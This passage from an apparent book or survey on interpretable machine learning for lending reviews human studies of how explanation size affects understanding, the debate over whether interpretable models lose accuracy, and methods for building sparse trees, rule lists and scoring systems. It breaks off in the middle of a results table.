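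People had to do three tasks, which were to work out a recommendation from the rules, check a given recommendation, and decide whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether a recommendation was right. Lage and colleagues ran three experiments on food and three on medicine. For each topic, one experiment varied the length of the rule set (two, five or ten lines) and the number of terms in each line's conclusion. Another varied the number of new concepts, and the last varied how often the relevant conditions appeared.

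A new concept here is a combination of conditions that the rules use as a unit. For example, the bank could define "sound finances" as low debts and few late payments, then use that phrase in its other rules.

The table shows how much each change slowed people down, in seconds per question. The last column gives each figure multiplied by the range the experiments covered.

| Added to the rules | Medicine | Food | Over the whole range |
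|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 1.2 | 1.0 | 8 to 9 |
| One term in each conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 | 5 to 7 |
| One new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 | about 24 |
| One repetition of the relevant conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 | 3 to 6 |

New concepts slowed people most, then length, then repetition, which had no statistically significant effect. The effect of length was significant in only one of the two subjects after correcting for the number of tests. (The text says this was food, but the results table shows medicine.)

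People also answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when a combination of conditions was written out in the rules than when it was named and defined on a separate line. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. A name makes the rules shorter, but the reader has to find and remember its definition. This could be a problem for methods that replace many features with a few named concepts, although familiar names would probably cause less trouble than newly learned ones.

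The comparison between concepts and length isn't quite fair, though. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer account by the same researchers, explains that participants needed every concept to reach the answer. They could skip irrelevant lines, so an extra line often meant only more text to scan, while an extra concept always meant another step of reasoning. The results still fit the idea that combining information is harder than finding it.

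None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, and the analysis of response times included only correct answers, so the effect of complexity would appear mainly as slower responses. The participants were also unusually capable, because Lage and colleagues analysed data from only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, and most of those they excluded had failed the practice questions.

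The type of question mattered more than the length of the rules. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a change in one fact would affect the answer than to work out a recommendation, and they were wrong more often. Ana faces the harder kind of question when she wants to know whether paying off a debt would get her the loan.

### Remembering a chart and using it

In *COGAM*, by Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), people studied charts that explained additive models of house prices. A bar can show the weight of a feature with a constant effect, but a feature whose effect changes, perhaps rising and then levelling off, needs a curve.

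Abdul and colleagues first measured how long 305 people took to study and memorise charts with four, eight or twelve features. They fitted a formula in which each bar adds 0.048 to the logarithm of the reading time. If this is the natural logarithm, twelve bars take about 47% longer than four:

$$e^{0.048 \times (12 - 4)} \approx 1.47$$

The same formula absurdly implies that 300 bars would take about a million times as long to read as twelve. Lage and colleagues found that each line of rules added about one second, which would make 300 lines take only about five minutes longer than none. The tasks were different, but the main problem is that both calculations go far beyond the sizes the researchers tested. Even within the tested range, the chart formula accounted for only about a third of the variation in reading time.

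A second study compared three explanations of house prices: a simple linear model with only bars, a full additive model with a curve for each feature, and one that mixed bars and curves. Participants studied an explanation, tried to reproduce parts of it from memory, and then answered what-if questions while looking at it again.

| | Bars | Mixture | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Shorter | Shorter | Longest |
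| Recall from memory | Better | Better | Worst |
| What-if questions | Worst | In between | Best |

The curves were hardest to remember but most useful when people could look at them, so George Miller's distinction between recall and understanding matters in practice. Testing people without the explanation in front of them would have favoured the bars, even though the bars were worst for the question Ana is most likely to ask.

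The format probably explains much of this result. A reader can look up the old and new values on a curve and compare them, but a bar requires multiplying a weight by the change. Some participants found this multiplication difficult, especially when the weight was negative.

Both studies used people who were good at reading charts. Of the 1,858 who attempted the second study, only 398 passed the screening test. The three groups add up to 381, and the paper does not account for the other 17. It is unclear which explanation people found easiest, because the statistical results favour the bars and the mixture, but the summary describes the bars as the hardest to understand.

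### A ceiling of 32

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) suggest a specific maximum in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They studied explanations that account for an image classifier's output by adding up points for visible things, or concepts. For example, a bed counts towards "bedroom" and a coffee table counts against it. Existing methods of this kind used between 112 and 1,197 concepts.

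Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts with each photograph and marked which ones were present. A computer added up the points for four possible classes, and participants chose the class they thought the model had predicted. The fourth group saw ten example photographs for each class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Time per photograph | Correct predictions |
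|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer overall and overlooked more of what was in the photograph. They also spent less time on each concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with eight, so they may have been less careful.

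Their predictions did not get worse, however. For the groups with concepts, the last column shows how often the class that got the most points from the concepts people marked matched the model's prediction. The computer did the arithmetic, so the study did not test whether anyone could combine 32 weights in their head. It showed only that people's mistakes in recognising objects harmed the predictions about as much with 32 concepts as with eight.

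The recommendation to use no more than 32 concepts is therefore based on recognition and on what people said they wanted. When participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how many predictions each explained correctly, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32. The most popular choice was 16, with 33%, and 8 was more popular than 32. Only 6% chose 64. Nobody tried to use an explanation with 64 concepts, so we don't know whether performance would have fallen with that many.

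Ramaswamy and colleagues note that the preferences might differ among experts. A developer looking for a fault may be willing to read a much longer explanation than someone recruited online.

### When longer explanations are better

Some researchers have found that people can benefit from more detail. Lage and colleagues describe a study by Kulesza and colleagues (2013), who varied the soundness (nothing but the truth) and completeness (the whole truth) of explanations for a recommendation system. Completeness was important for helping people form an accurate picture of how the system worked. Lage and colleagues also cite Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) and Elomaa for the finding that larger models can be more interpretable.

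These results don't necessarily conflict with the others. A short explanation can be easy to use and still give the wrong idea of the model. The bank's one-line surrogate is easier to apply than any of the explanations in these experiments, but it gets some of the black box's refusals wrong. A second condition might make it more informative but slower to read. Lage and colleagues say it's unclear whether the disagreement comes from differences in definitions of interpretability, models, tasks or subjects.

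Researchers also need to distinguish how understandable people say a model is from what they can do with it. In the first apartment experiment, people expressed slightly more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but they did not follow it more closely. The difference in confidence was no longer significant in the second experiment.

### When correct explanations do not help

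The accuracy of an explanation can also matter less to readers than we might expect. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people and explanations of equal length. Participants saw jagged curves and predicted whether a simulated AI system would put each one in class A or class B.

The class of each curve depended on a stretch of 30 of its 200 points, which contained an added peak for class A or an added valley for class B. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the explanation, which highlighted part of the curve. For one group, the highlighting was in the right place. For the other three, Baer and colleagues moved it sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch.

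Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the system's answer each time, and then predicted its answers for another 20 without feedback. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the system used.

| Correctness of the explanation | Correct predictions | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
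| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. Readers' predictions got significantly worse when the explanations' correctness fell from 85% to 70%, but not when it fell further to 55%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Improving an explanation from 55% to 70% correct would therefore raise its score, but it gave readers in this experiment almost no benefit.

Even with the fully correct explanation, many participants stayed close to guessing, while others did very well. The explanation was short and, apart from a little visual noise, not misleading, but it showed only where to look. Participants had to work out for themselves that a peak meant class A and a valley meant class B. A list that shows Ana "debt share" has the same weakness.

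Some people predicted the system's answers accurately but described the wrong pattern, so the two tests of understanding sometimes gave different results. Participants' ratings of the explanation were related to their accuracy only when the explanation was fully correct. A bank that asked customers whether they found an explanation helpful might therefore not discover that it was wrong.

Baer and colleagues also review earlier comparisons of explanation methods on images. One, by Colin and colleagues, found no clear link between how correct a method's explanations were and how well people could predict the model's output. For some sets of images, more correct explanations went with worse predictions by people. The methods also differed in other ways, and the more correct explanations may have been harder to read because they were more complex.

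### No test with hundreds of features

None of these experiments shows what happens with 300 features. The largest explanations people worked with had eight weights, ten lines of rules, twelve charted features or 32 concepts. Given the trouble people had with eight weights, probably nobody could work out the combined effect of 300 in their head. But a table of 300 weights may still be useful, because many questions about it require only one or two rows.

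The participants were also members of the public who spent a few minutes or less on each explanation. An auditor may have weeks, and can sort the table by weight or search it for a particular feature. To find out how much this helps, researchers could give auditors versions of the same model with 10, 30, 100 and 300 features. They could ask the auditors to find the effect of one more late payment, the combined effect of a dozen changes, and any features that stand in for a forbidden one such as ethnicity. Finding the effect of a late payment might take hardly any longer with 300 features than with 10. Finding stand-ins could become much harder, because the auditor would have to judge every row and might also have to consider combinations of rows.

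## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

The bank could avoid much of this trouble by choosing a classifier that its staff can understand. It would first want to know how many more loans such a classifier would get wrong, and researchers have disagreed about that for 25 years.

### The claim that accuracy requires complexity

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman, who invented random forests, argued that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" (quoted in Rudin 2025, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*). He called this conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction.

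DARPA, the US military's research agency, presented the same idea in a well-known chart for its explainable AI programme. It showed neural networks at one end, with the best predictions and the worst explanations, and decision trees at the other. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin objected that the chart did not come from real data. She argued that complex classifiers often do no better than much simpler ones when the data are structured and have meaningful features. A credit file has such features, because an income or a number of late payments means something by itself, unlike a single pixel of a photograph.

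In the 2025 paper, Rudin adds that Breiman probably had the wrong simple models in mind. A linear model has to change its score by the same amount for every year of age, but the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, a curve that an additive model can follow. Breiman also judged decision trees by CART, a 1984 method that he helped develop. CART picks one question at a time and never searches for the best whole tree, a search that would have been impractical on the computers of the time.

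Later tests only partly support the point about CART. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared ordinary decision trees with GOSDT, a method that searches for the best small tree. GOSDT's trees were much smaller, which made them easier to read, but they were slightly less accurate, so they didn't improve on the B that Breiman gave trees for prediction. They also took about a hundred times as long to train.

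Rudin also draws on her team's work from 2007 onward, which used electrical records going back to the 1880s to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Because the power company's engineers could understand the logistic model, their comments helped the team find faults in the data and make better predictions.

### Why a smaller class of models can predict as well

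A large class of models always fits the training data at least as well as a smaller class inside it. For example, a sum of 300 features becomes a sum of three if the other 297 weights are zero, so the larger class includes the best three-feature sum. But the bank cares about new applicants, and the larger class can predict less accurately for them because it also fits chance patterns in the training data.

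We can calculate this effect for a weighted sum that predicts a number, such as how much a borrower will repay. Suppose the bank fits *p* weights to *n* past loans by least squares. Let σ² be the variance of the part of repayment that nobody could predict, and *b* the average squared error from patterns that the chosen features miss. The expected squared errors are

$$\text{past loans: } b + \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{p}{n}\right), \qquad \text{new loans: } b + \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n}\right)$$

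where the new borrowers have the same features as the past ones but different luck. If the bank has 1,000 past loans, σ² is 1 and only the first three features matter, the errors are:

| Features used | Error on past loans | Error on new loans |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 | 1.003 |
| 300 | 0.700 | 1.300 |

The 300-feature sum looks much better on past loans and is much worse on new ones.

If the other 297 features contain useful information, the three-feature sum still predicts new loans better as long as *b* is less than 297σ²/*n*. The patterns it misses can therefore be worth up to 30% of the noise with 1,000 past loans, but only 0.3% with 100,000. So a small model might be the most accurate choice for a small lender but a poor one for a large lender. Modern methods reduce the error from extra features by shrinking their weights towards zero, so the real difference on 1,000 loans would be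 smaller than in the table.

### The Rashomon set

Breiman also observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film *Rashomon*, in which four people give different accounts of the same crimes. Rudin thinks the effect undermines Breiman's own dilemma, because if there are many good models, some of them are probably simple.

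Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned this idea into mathematics. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, the Rashomon set contains every model whose training error is within θ of the best:

$$R(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \,\}$$

Here $\hat{L}$ is the error on the training data and $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest error. If the bank's best classifier gets 20% of past loans wrong and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every classifier in the class that gets at most 21% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that is in the set.

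One version of their argument treats the simple models as a random sample from the larger class. If a share *r* of the larger class is good, the chance that at least one of *m* simple models is good is

$$1 - (1 - r)^m$$

With *r* = 1%, 459 simple models are enough for a 99% chance.

The ratios that Semenova, Rudin and Parr measured are far smaller than 1%. They used decision trees seven questions deep on 38 datasets, with θ at five percentage points, and the ratios they counted as large were around 10⁻³⁹. There are about 3 × 10¹¹ trees of depth three on 20 yes-or-no features. If these were a random sample, the chance that at least one was good would be about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. Semenova, Rudin and Parr call the random sample artificial. With ratios this small, a good tree of depth three is likely to exist only if simple models are much more likely to be good than random ones.

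A second version drops the random sample and assumes instead that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance δ, and that the loss is smooth, so that a small change to a model changes its loss by at most *K* times the size of the change. A large Rashomon set then contains many simple models. But under these assumptions there is always a simple model that is at most *K*δ worse than the best, even if the set is small. The existence of a good simple model therefore follows mostly from the assumption that simple models can closely imitate complex ones, and the size of the set mainly determines how many simple models there are to choose from. The smoothness condition also excludes the share of wrong decisions, the most obvious measure of a classifier, because a decision flips suddenly when a score crosses the cut-off.

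Simple models may be worse at imitating complex ones when there are many features. Semenova, Rudin and Parr list a known result for models made of *N* constant pieces, such as a decision tree with *N* end points. With *d* features, the upper bound on the best imitation's error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$. Halving this bound takes eight times as many pieces with three features and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ times as many with 300. The real error can be much smaller than the bound. If the complex model's output depends almost entirely on three of the 300 features, a small tree can still do well.

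The bank could not check most of these conditions, but Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest an indirect sign. On the datasets with the largest ratios, the training accuracies of five standard methods, from logistic regression to random forests, were within about five percentage points of each other. If several methods perform this similarly on the bank's data, it is probably worth searching for a simple model that does as well. However, a five-point difference could still mean 500 more wrong decisions for every 10,000 applicants.

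### How noise favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that simple models often do well on data about people because the outcomes are partly random. For example, two applicants with identical files can have different outcomes if one loses a job. They report estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy.

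Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes it more variable whether a given prediction turns out to be right.
2. A model's results on training data therefore become a worse guide to its results on new data.
3. Analysts notice this when they test their models, and switch to a simpler class.
4. A larger share of the models in the simpler class is good.

If a classifier is wrong 5% of the time, its measured error on 1,000 test loans has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. At a 30% error rate, the standard error is 1.4 points, which makes small differences between models harder to detect.

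Noise also shrinks the differences themselves. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of *e*, and chance then reverses each outcome with probability ρ. The new error rate is

$$\rho + (1 - 2\rho)\,e$$

If 20% of the outcomes were reversed, two classifiers with error rates of 5% and 10% would have error rates of 23% and 26%. The gap falls from five percentage points to three, so more models have error rates within any fixed θ of the best model's.

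In experiments with decision trees, Semenova, Chen and colleagues found that the best depth fell as they added noise. For step 4, they measured Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets, and the ratio fell as trees became deeper or linear models gained terms. When they reversed up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of good trees increased on average. Credit data from FICO, the US credit-scoring company, and data on rearrests were among the datasets that were already noisy and had many good trees from the start.

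They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments. The third step also depends on how much data the analyst has. With millions of loans, the data can support a complex model even when the outcome is noisy, just as a large lender could benefit from more features in the earlier calculation.

### Additive models against black boxes

Benchmarks measure the loss in accuracy more directly. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes what is probably the oldest result, which is Hand's. Simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets, though the remaining difference could still matter a great deal to a bank.

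Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models in 68,500 runs on 20 tabular datasets. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for such data, which still allows for a trade-off on average or on particular datasets.

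The much larger *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, testing nine methods at predicting numbers on 137 datasets and seven at classification on the other 79. In classification, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that builds its curves from many small trees, had a slight advantage. Naive Bayes did poorly, and the results for the rest overlapped too much to rank them clearly. The study included no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy the bank would lose by giving one up.

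In this benchmark, additive models and trees were worse at predicting numbers on datasets with more features, and methods that look up the most similar past cases were much worse. Linear models still did well, as did symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Extra features probably had little effect on symbolic regression because it began by choosing at most 12. For classification, splitting the datasets into those with few and many features produced no consistent ranking. The datasets with "many" features probably often had far fewer than 100.

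The best recent figures on how much accuracy interpretable models lose compared with black boxes come from *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026). Its comparison includes tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many other tables. After seeing labelled examples, these networks can classify new cases without further training. The table gives the average percentage of cases each model classified correctly in four collections of datasets.

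| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| Random forest | 84.2 | 86.7 | 79.7 | 82.4 |
| EBM (additive) | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Neural additive model | 82.7 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 80.8 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

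If we weight the collections by their number of datasets, the EBM was 1.1 points behind CatBoost and 3.5 points behind TabICLv2. Logistic regression was 6.1 points behind CatBoost, which supports Rudin's view that linear models are too simple to represent interpretable models in general. (Selbæk and Hammer's comparison also favoured the black box only slightly, by 0.017 in AUC.)

The comparison with TabICLv2 is less favourable to Rudin. She wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had not "made a dent" on many noisy problems because they can't. A year later, TabICLv2, a neural network, beat boosted trees by 1.4 to 3.1 points in all four collections of datasets. These collections mix noisy and predictable datasets, so the gains could be smaller on credit data. But we can no longer safely assume that all good methods will perform equally well on tabular data.

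Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training cases per dataset. This limit probably helps the foundation model, which has already learned from other tables, and may hide some of the advantage complex models gain from large amounts of data. A bank with 100,000 past loans would have to run its own comparison.

### Accuracy from explanations of single cases

Two new methods keep most of a foundation model's accuracy by no longer using a single explanation for every case. Eisenberg and colleagues' method fits one weighted sum to all the data, then adjusts it for each new case using similar past cases that the foundation model selects. On average, it scored 1.1 points below TabICLv2.

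On ten datasets, the shared sum alone classified 76.1% of cases correctly, and the individual corrections raised this to 89.9%. Ana would receive a short formula that actually produced her score, but an auditor would have a different formula to check for every applicant. The foundation model also influences each formula, so a feature with a weight of zero can still affect the decision by changing which past cases count as similar.

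*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) explains a classifier's decisions by past cases instead of features. The classifier predicts a weighted average of earlier outcomes, and anyone can inspect the weights. On 55 datasets, it classified 82.9% of cases correctly, compared with 83.3% for the black-box version.

However, the accurate version spreads its weights over many past cases. The effective number behind each prediction, calculated from entropy as for feature attributions, was typically 29% of the training data, which would be about 2,900 of 10,000 past loans. When Miftachov and colleagues allowed only five past cases per prediction, accuracy fell to 81.3%, two points below the black box. A loan officer could look up five earlier applicants but couldn't see why they count as similar to Ana, because the network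 measures similarity in 512 dimensions of its own.

### Two features against COMPAS

The best-known example in this debate is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its questionnaire has 137 items. In 2018, Dressel and Farid used records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to compare how well COMPAS and much simpler models predicted who would be arrested again within two years.

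| Model | Features | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Disputed | 65.4% |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 66.8% |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 66.6% |
| Support vector machine (a more complex classifier) | 7 | 65.2% |

The two features were age and the number of previous convictions. All four models were only moderately better than predicting that nobody would be arrested again, which would have been right about 55% of the time.

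Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, replied that the risk score uses only six inputs and that most of the 137 items serve to assess what help a defendant needs. If so, Dressel and Farid compared two features with six, and their result doesn't show that the other 135 items were useless. The score may still depend on more than six items, because one input can be a scale that combines several answers. The company keeps the full formula secret, so outsiders can't check how many items affect the score.

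The case supports Rudin on one important point, since courts were using a secret formula that did no better than one that would fit in a sentence. It is weaker evidence that complexity never helps predict rearrest, because Dressel and Farid didn't have the questionnaire answers and couldn't test whether a better model could have used them. Still, rearrest depends partly on chance and on where the police patrol, and a longer questionnaire can't remove that uncertainty.

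### Few benchmarks have hundreds of features

Two and six features are both far from 300, and most benchmarks are not much closer. The table shows the range of feature counts in several comparisons.

| Comparison | Datasets | Range of features | Datasets with more than 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elkano and colleagues | 18 | 3 to 33 | None |
| Selbæk and Hammer | 13 | Up to 57 | None |
| Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues | 40 | 2 to 85 | None |
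| Semenova, Rudin and Parr | 38 | 3 to 784, mostly 15 to 25 | At least one |
| Miftachov and colleagues | 55 | 3 to 970 | At least one |
| Ren and colleagues | 12 | 57 to 754 | 10 |

An average over 55 datasets can hide a large loss of accuracy on the few widest ones. In the only comparison here where most datasets were wide, Ren and colleagues' single decision tree was less accurate than a random forest on all 12 datasets. It was an ordinary tree, so an additive model might have done much better.

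Whether a small model has to lose accuracy depends on how the useful information is spread over the features. Suppose 301 independent yes-or-no features each point to the correct class 55% of the time, and a classifier takes a majority vote of some of them.

| Features in the vote | Correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 31 | 71% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 301 | 96% |

No set of five features can come close to 96% accuracy here. If the features were mostly redundant, as many entries in a credit file are, five might be nearly as good as 301.

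Data on behaviour, such as the web pages people visit, probably resembles the table more than a credit file does. Few people visit any given page, and each visit reveals little. If 1% of people visit each page, a rule that mentions five pages applies to at most 5% of people, and the rest get a default answer. Text has the same problem because most words are missing from most documents.

Rudin distinguishes noisy problems from those, such as recognizing images or speech, where the input determines the answer. A given photograph of a chair always has the same correct label, so models can keep improving until they make almost no mistakes. She accepts that complex neural networks dominate vision and language, where a single pixel or sound measurement also means little to a reader.

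Small models can do better than large ones on genetic data with thousands of features, because there are often few patients to learn from. Xue and colleagues' leukaemia classifier, which had data on only 72 patients, became more accurate when it discarded nearly all its features. With so few patients, many different small sets of genes may predict equally well. A doctor could read any of these models, but another sample of patients might produce a different list of genes, so the doctor shouldn't assume that the listed genes cause the disease.

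### Accurate on 300 features, or readable

The majority vote over 301 features is an additive model, so additive models can be very accurate on hundreds of features. But in the benchmarks, they count as interpretable because of their form, regardless of their size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, for example, limited its decision trees to six questions per path but did not limit the number of curves in an additive model.

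An EBM on all the bank's features would have 300 curves. As with the 300 weights, an auditor could look at each one but could not take them all in together. If the bank also let the model combine features in pairs, there would be 44,850 possible pairs.

Rudin has a stricter standard, counting a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. She expects sparse additive models and sparse trees to be accurate enough for most noisy problems. The EBM's small average loss of accuracy in the benchmarks doesn't test this claim for problems with 300 features, because an EBM that uses all 300 would fill many sheets.

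The bank could test this on its own data by fitting additive models with 3, 10, 30 and 300 features and comparing their accuracy on held-out loans. If accuracy stops rising at ten features, the bank can use a readable model and lose almost no accuracy. If accuracy is still rising at 300, the bank will have to decide how many extra wrong decisions it will accept for a readable model.

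## Building a small model from many features

Before the bank can compare models with 3, 10 and 300 features, it has to decide which three or ten to keep. It could try every set of five features from eight candidates, since there are only 56, but 300 candidates give about 19.6 billion sets. Trying them all at a thousandth of a second each would take more than seven months, and there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ sets of ten. Methods for building small models therefore have to work without trying most of the combinations.

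### A price for every weight

The L1 penalty avoids the search entirely by charging for every weight in a sum. If the features are on a common scale and *y* is the outcome measured from its average, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i - \sum_j w_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The first part is the error on past loans, and the second adds up the sizes of the weights. For a choice between approving and refusing, a logistic loss replaces the squared error. When the features are uncorrelated, the penalty moves each weight towards zero by λ from its unpenalized value, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.1, a weight of 0.4 becomes 0.3 and a weight of 0.06 becomes exactly 0, which removes the feature. A penalty on squared weights would also shrink them but would almost never remove a feature.

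In the earlier example with 1,000 past loans and 297 useless features, chance alone gives each useless feature a weight of about 0.03 in either direction. At λ = 0.05, about 34 useless features stay in the model. At λ = 0.1, fewer than one stays on average, but the bank also loses every useful feature with a weight below 0.1.

Training is fast because any minimum of the formula is the lowest one, and each pass through the weights takes time proportional to their number. Malioutov and Meel (2018), in *MLIC*, trained an L1-penalised logistic regression on 49,990 cases with 1,050 features in 0.2 seconds. However, λ controls the number of features only indirectly, so the bank would have to try several values.

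### Searching for the best small tree

For a tree, we can charge for size directly. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, describe the usual objective for a tree *T* with *S*(*T*) end points:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\,[\,T(x_i) \neq y_i\,] + \lambda\, S(T)$$

With λ = 0.01, an extra end point is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the past decisions.

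Methods such as CART, which pick one question at a time, are greedy. An optimal method has to consider every question at every position, but branch and bound lets it skip most of them. Suppose the program has found a tree that starts with late payments and has an objective of 0.18. If it can prove that every tree starting with account age has an objective of at least 0.20, it can skip them all. Some of these proofs are easy. For example, if giving a whole group the same answer is wrong for less than 1% of all applicants, no further question in that group can reduce the error by as much as the extra end point adds to the objective.

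Once the top question is fixed, the program can solve the two branches separately. Without any bounds, a tree of depth *d* on *p* yes-or-no features then requires about $2^{d-1}p^d$ splits to be checked:

| Depth | 20 features | 300 features | 3,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32,000 | 108 million | 108 billion |
| 4 | 1.3 million | 65 billion | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 51 million | 3.9 × 10¹³ | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ |

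The last column is realistic for the bank because a numerical feature such as income needs a separate yes-or-no feature for each possible threshold, and 300 features with ten thresholds each make 3,000. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen, 2026) describes the run time as exponential in the number of features. For a fixed depth, it is actually a power of that number, but the power is high enough to be a problem. Babbar and colleagues report that optimal methods work on medium-sized datasets with tens of features but scale poorly to hundreds, while the run time of greedy methods grows only in proportion to the number of features.

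The reward for all this work is modest. Babbar and colleagues cite an average gap of one to two percentage points between greedy and optimal trees, though on some datasets it reaches ten. (The earlier GOSDT result doesn't contradict this, because the ordinary trees in that benchmark were much larger.)

Babbar and colleagues recently noticed that greedy choices do most of their harm near the top of a tree. Their method, SPLIT, searches thoroughly for the first few questions, assuming greedy choices below them, and then improves the lower branches. It is over 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

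*Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) presents ConTree, a program that searches the thresholds of numerical features directly and skips those that resemble thresholds already checked. The paper reports 5% better test accuracy than greedy methods, but ConTree is still practical only to a depth of three or four. It also finishes the left side of the tree before starting on the right, so stopping it early can produce a lopsided tree that is worse than a greedy one. Kiossou and colleagues' version starts from the greedy choices, then allows one departure from them, then two, and so on. It gives a good tree whenever the user stops it, and the best one if the user waits long enough.

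### Rule lists and whole-number scores

A rule list is a series of rules that the bank applies in order until one fits:

*If the applicant has paid late more than twice, refuse. Otherwise, if debts take less than 30% of income, approve. Otherwise, if income is at least €5,000, approve. Otherwise refuse.*

The objective is again the share of wrong decisions plus a penalty for each rule. The order of the rules gives a useful bound. Later rules never apply to applicants whom the first two rules have already decided, so the errors of those two are final. If their errors and penalties already exceed the total for the best complete list so far, the program can discard every list that begins with them. Without such bounds, the program would have to search about 215 million ordered choices of three one-feature conditions from 300 yes-or-no features, or about 6 × 10¹⁵ if each rule can combine two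 features.

An integer scoring system is a weighted sum whose weights are small whole numbers, so people can add it up without a calculator. Training minimises the share of wrong decisions plus a penalty for each nonzero weight. Training with fractional weights and then rounding them would be easier, but 50 features with weights of 0.4 would all be rounded to zero, even if together they decided many cases. With weights from −5 to 5, there are 1,331 possible scoring systems for three features and about 10³¹² for 300.

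In the simplest version, every weight is 1 and the model is a checklist, such as approving anyone who meets at least three of five conditions. Malioutov and Meel note that such checklists are popular in medicine and finance, and that a decision tree cannot represent them efficiently. A majority vote over 101 features, for example, takes one line as a checklist but would need an enormous tree. Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues describe sparse rule lists and scoring systems as surprisingly effective on real data but very demanding to compute, in *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization* (2024).

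### Handing the problem to a constraint solver

Malioutov and Meel give this kind of search to a MaxSAT solver, a general program that satisfies as many weighted yes-or-no constraints as it can. Their rules consist of up to three groups of conditions. A case has to meet at least one condition in every group, or, in another version, every condition in at least one group. They minimise

$$|R| + \lambda\,|E_R|$$

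where |*R*| is the number of conditions in the rule and |*E<sub>R</sub>*| the number of training cases it gets wrong. Here λ is the price of a mistake, so a larger λ gives longer and more accurate rules.

The solver sets on/off switches to minimize a total penalty. Each feature has a switch in each group that determines whether the rule uses it there, and turning it on adds 1 to the penalty. Each training case has a switch that exempts it from the rule, which adds λ. The rule must correctly classify every case that isn't exempt. With 1,050 features, three groups and 49,990 cases, there are 3,150 feature switches and 49,990 exemption switches.

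The table shows six of the nine datasets. The solver had 2,000 seconds for each training run.

| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no features | Solver's rule | Random forest | Conditions in the rule | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
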